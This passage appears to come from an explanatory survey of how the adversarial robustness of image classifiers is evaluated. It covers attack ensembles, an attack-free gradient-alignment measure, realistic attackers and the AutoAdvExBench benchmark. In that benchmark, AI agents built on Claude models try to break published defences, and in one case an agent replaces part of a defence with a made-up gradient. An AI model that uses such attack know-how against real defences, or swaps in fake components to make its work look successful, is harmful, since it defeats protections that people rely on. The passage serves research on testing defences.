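Scionis and colleagues suggest saving time by testing a new defence first with the ensemble that uses the fewest queries, and rejecting it if its curve is already below an established defence's curve from the full ensemble. More queries could only lower the new defence's curve, so it would also score lower on the full ensemble. This doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust, because both curves are only upper bounds on robustness, and a better attack might lower the established defence's curve by more.

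A more serious limit is that every attack in the ensembles is white-box and follows the gradient. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles therefore can't fairly test defences that obscure the gradient. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases. The ensembles' scores also compare each attack only with the best results from the same pool, so a score near 100% doesn't rule out a stronger attack outside it.

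### Measures that run no attack

Wang and colleagues propose estimating robustness without making any adversarial examples. Their starting point is that the gradients of robust networks tend to follow the visible structure of an image, while those of fragile networks look more like scattered noise. Their measure, Structural Gradient Alignment, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for an ordinary image, using the model's own answer as the label.
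2. Keep only the signs of the gradient values, sometimes after discarding the smallest.
3. Find the edges in the image and in the resulting map of signs.
4. Measure how much the two sets of edges overlap, and average the result over several images.

One of the overlap measures is the Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the two sets of edge pixels. If each set has 100 pixels and they share 40, the score is 80/200 = 0.4. A higher score should mean a more robust model.

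Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, using ten unlabelled photographs unrelated to the models' tasks. The method has 4,608 settings, and they chose the one that spread the models' scores furthest apart, which requires no knowledge of how robust the models are. The resulting ranking agreed with PGD's on 83.7% of pairs of models, compared with about 50% for guessing. With a single photograph, agreement was 78.3%. Ranking 14 ImageNet networks took 18 seconds.

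That is useful for a first look at a large collection of models. But if 84% of pairs are in the right order, about 15 of the 91 pairs among 14 networks are in the wrong order, while PGD and AutoAttack disagreed on only three. Agreement with PGD was lower, at 73%, for models that answer questions about pictures. The best possible settings would have raised overall agreement to 97.8%, but finding them required knowing the correct order in advance.

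The score is neither an accuracy nor a bound on accuracy, and a low score proves nothing about any particular image. Wang and colleagues have no general theory linking alignment to robustness, and they judge their measure by its agreement with attacks, so attacks remain the standard. Since the measure depends on the gradient, a defence that masks gradients might distort the score. Wang and colleagues recommend the measure as a first stage before a full test.

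### Can AI agents write the attacks?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which an AI agent might save. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents can break defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

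Carlini and colleagues selected 211 varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code running for only 46 after a few hours of work on each. Those 46 papers gave 51 implementations. The researchers added 24 tidier versions of known defences from a self-study course.

In 2025, the best agent on the original code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only six to nine of them, depending on which of the benchmark's own counts is correct, but it did better on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24 compared with 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

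The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the 51 defences show where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make the whole defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Extend FGSM to PGD | 11 |

The agent had working FGSM attacks on 13 defences and turned 11 of these attacks into successful PGD attacks. It failed on far more defences while trying to run the code and obtain a useful gradient than while repeating the FGSM step. In one case, it replaced part of a defence with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values.

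Some of the failures had little to do with adversarial examples. Sixteen of the defences used an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, and no agent broke any of them. Excluding those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 11 out of 35, or 31%. AI agents have improved a great deal since these tests, so the 2025 scores probably understate their current abilities.

### Real attackers and small budgets

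Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues object that real attackers seldom compute gradients. For example, attackers got phishing pages past a commercial detector by cropping, masking or blurring images. If most attackers work like this, a white-box test with PGD or AutoAttack measures a danger that few systems face.

The usual reply, also given in the 2019 guidelines, is that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under larger ones. This must be true when a looser threat model permits every change that the small budget permits. For example, someone who can upload any picture to a website can also upload one that differs from the original by 8 levels per value, so worst-case accuracy for that website can't be higher than worst-case accuracy within the small budget.

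This reply shows that harmful images exist, but not that attackers will look for them or find them. A company deciding how to spend its security budget needs to know whether attackers will look and whether they will succeed.

Robustness to small changes also doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of change. The tutorial on Ecosyste.ms adds heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classifies 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many types of image damage, but a good AutoAttack score isn't evidence that a model can cope with a particular type. The developers of a phishing detector therefore have to test it on cropped and blurred images to find out whether it withstands those changes.

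Small budgets and gradient steps also suit images better than text. A pixel value can change by a tiny amount and still be valid, but an attacker who changes text has to replace one word with another. The gradient describes only very small changes, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a word.
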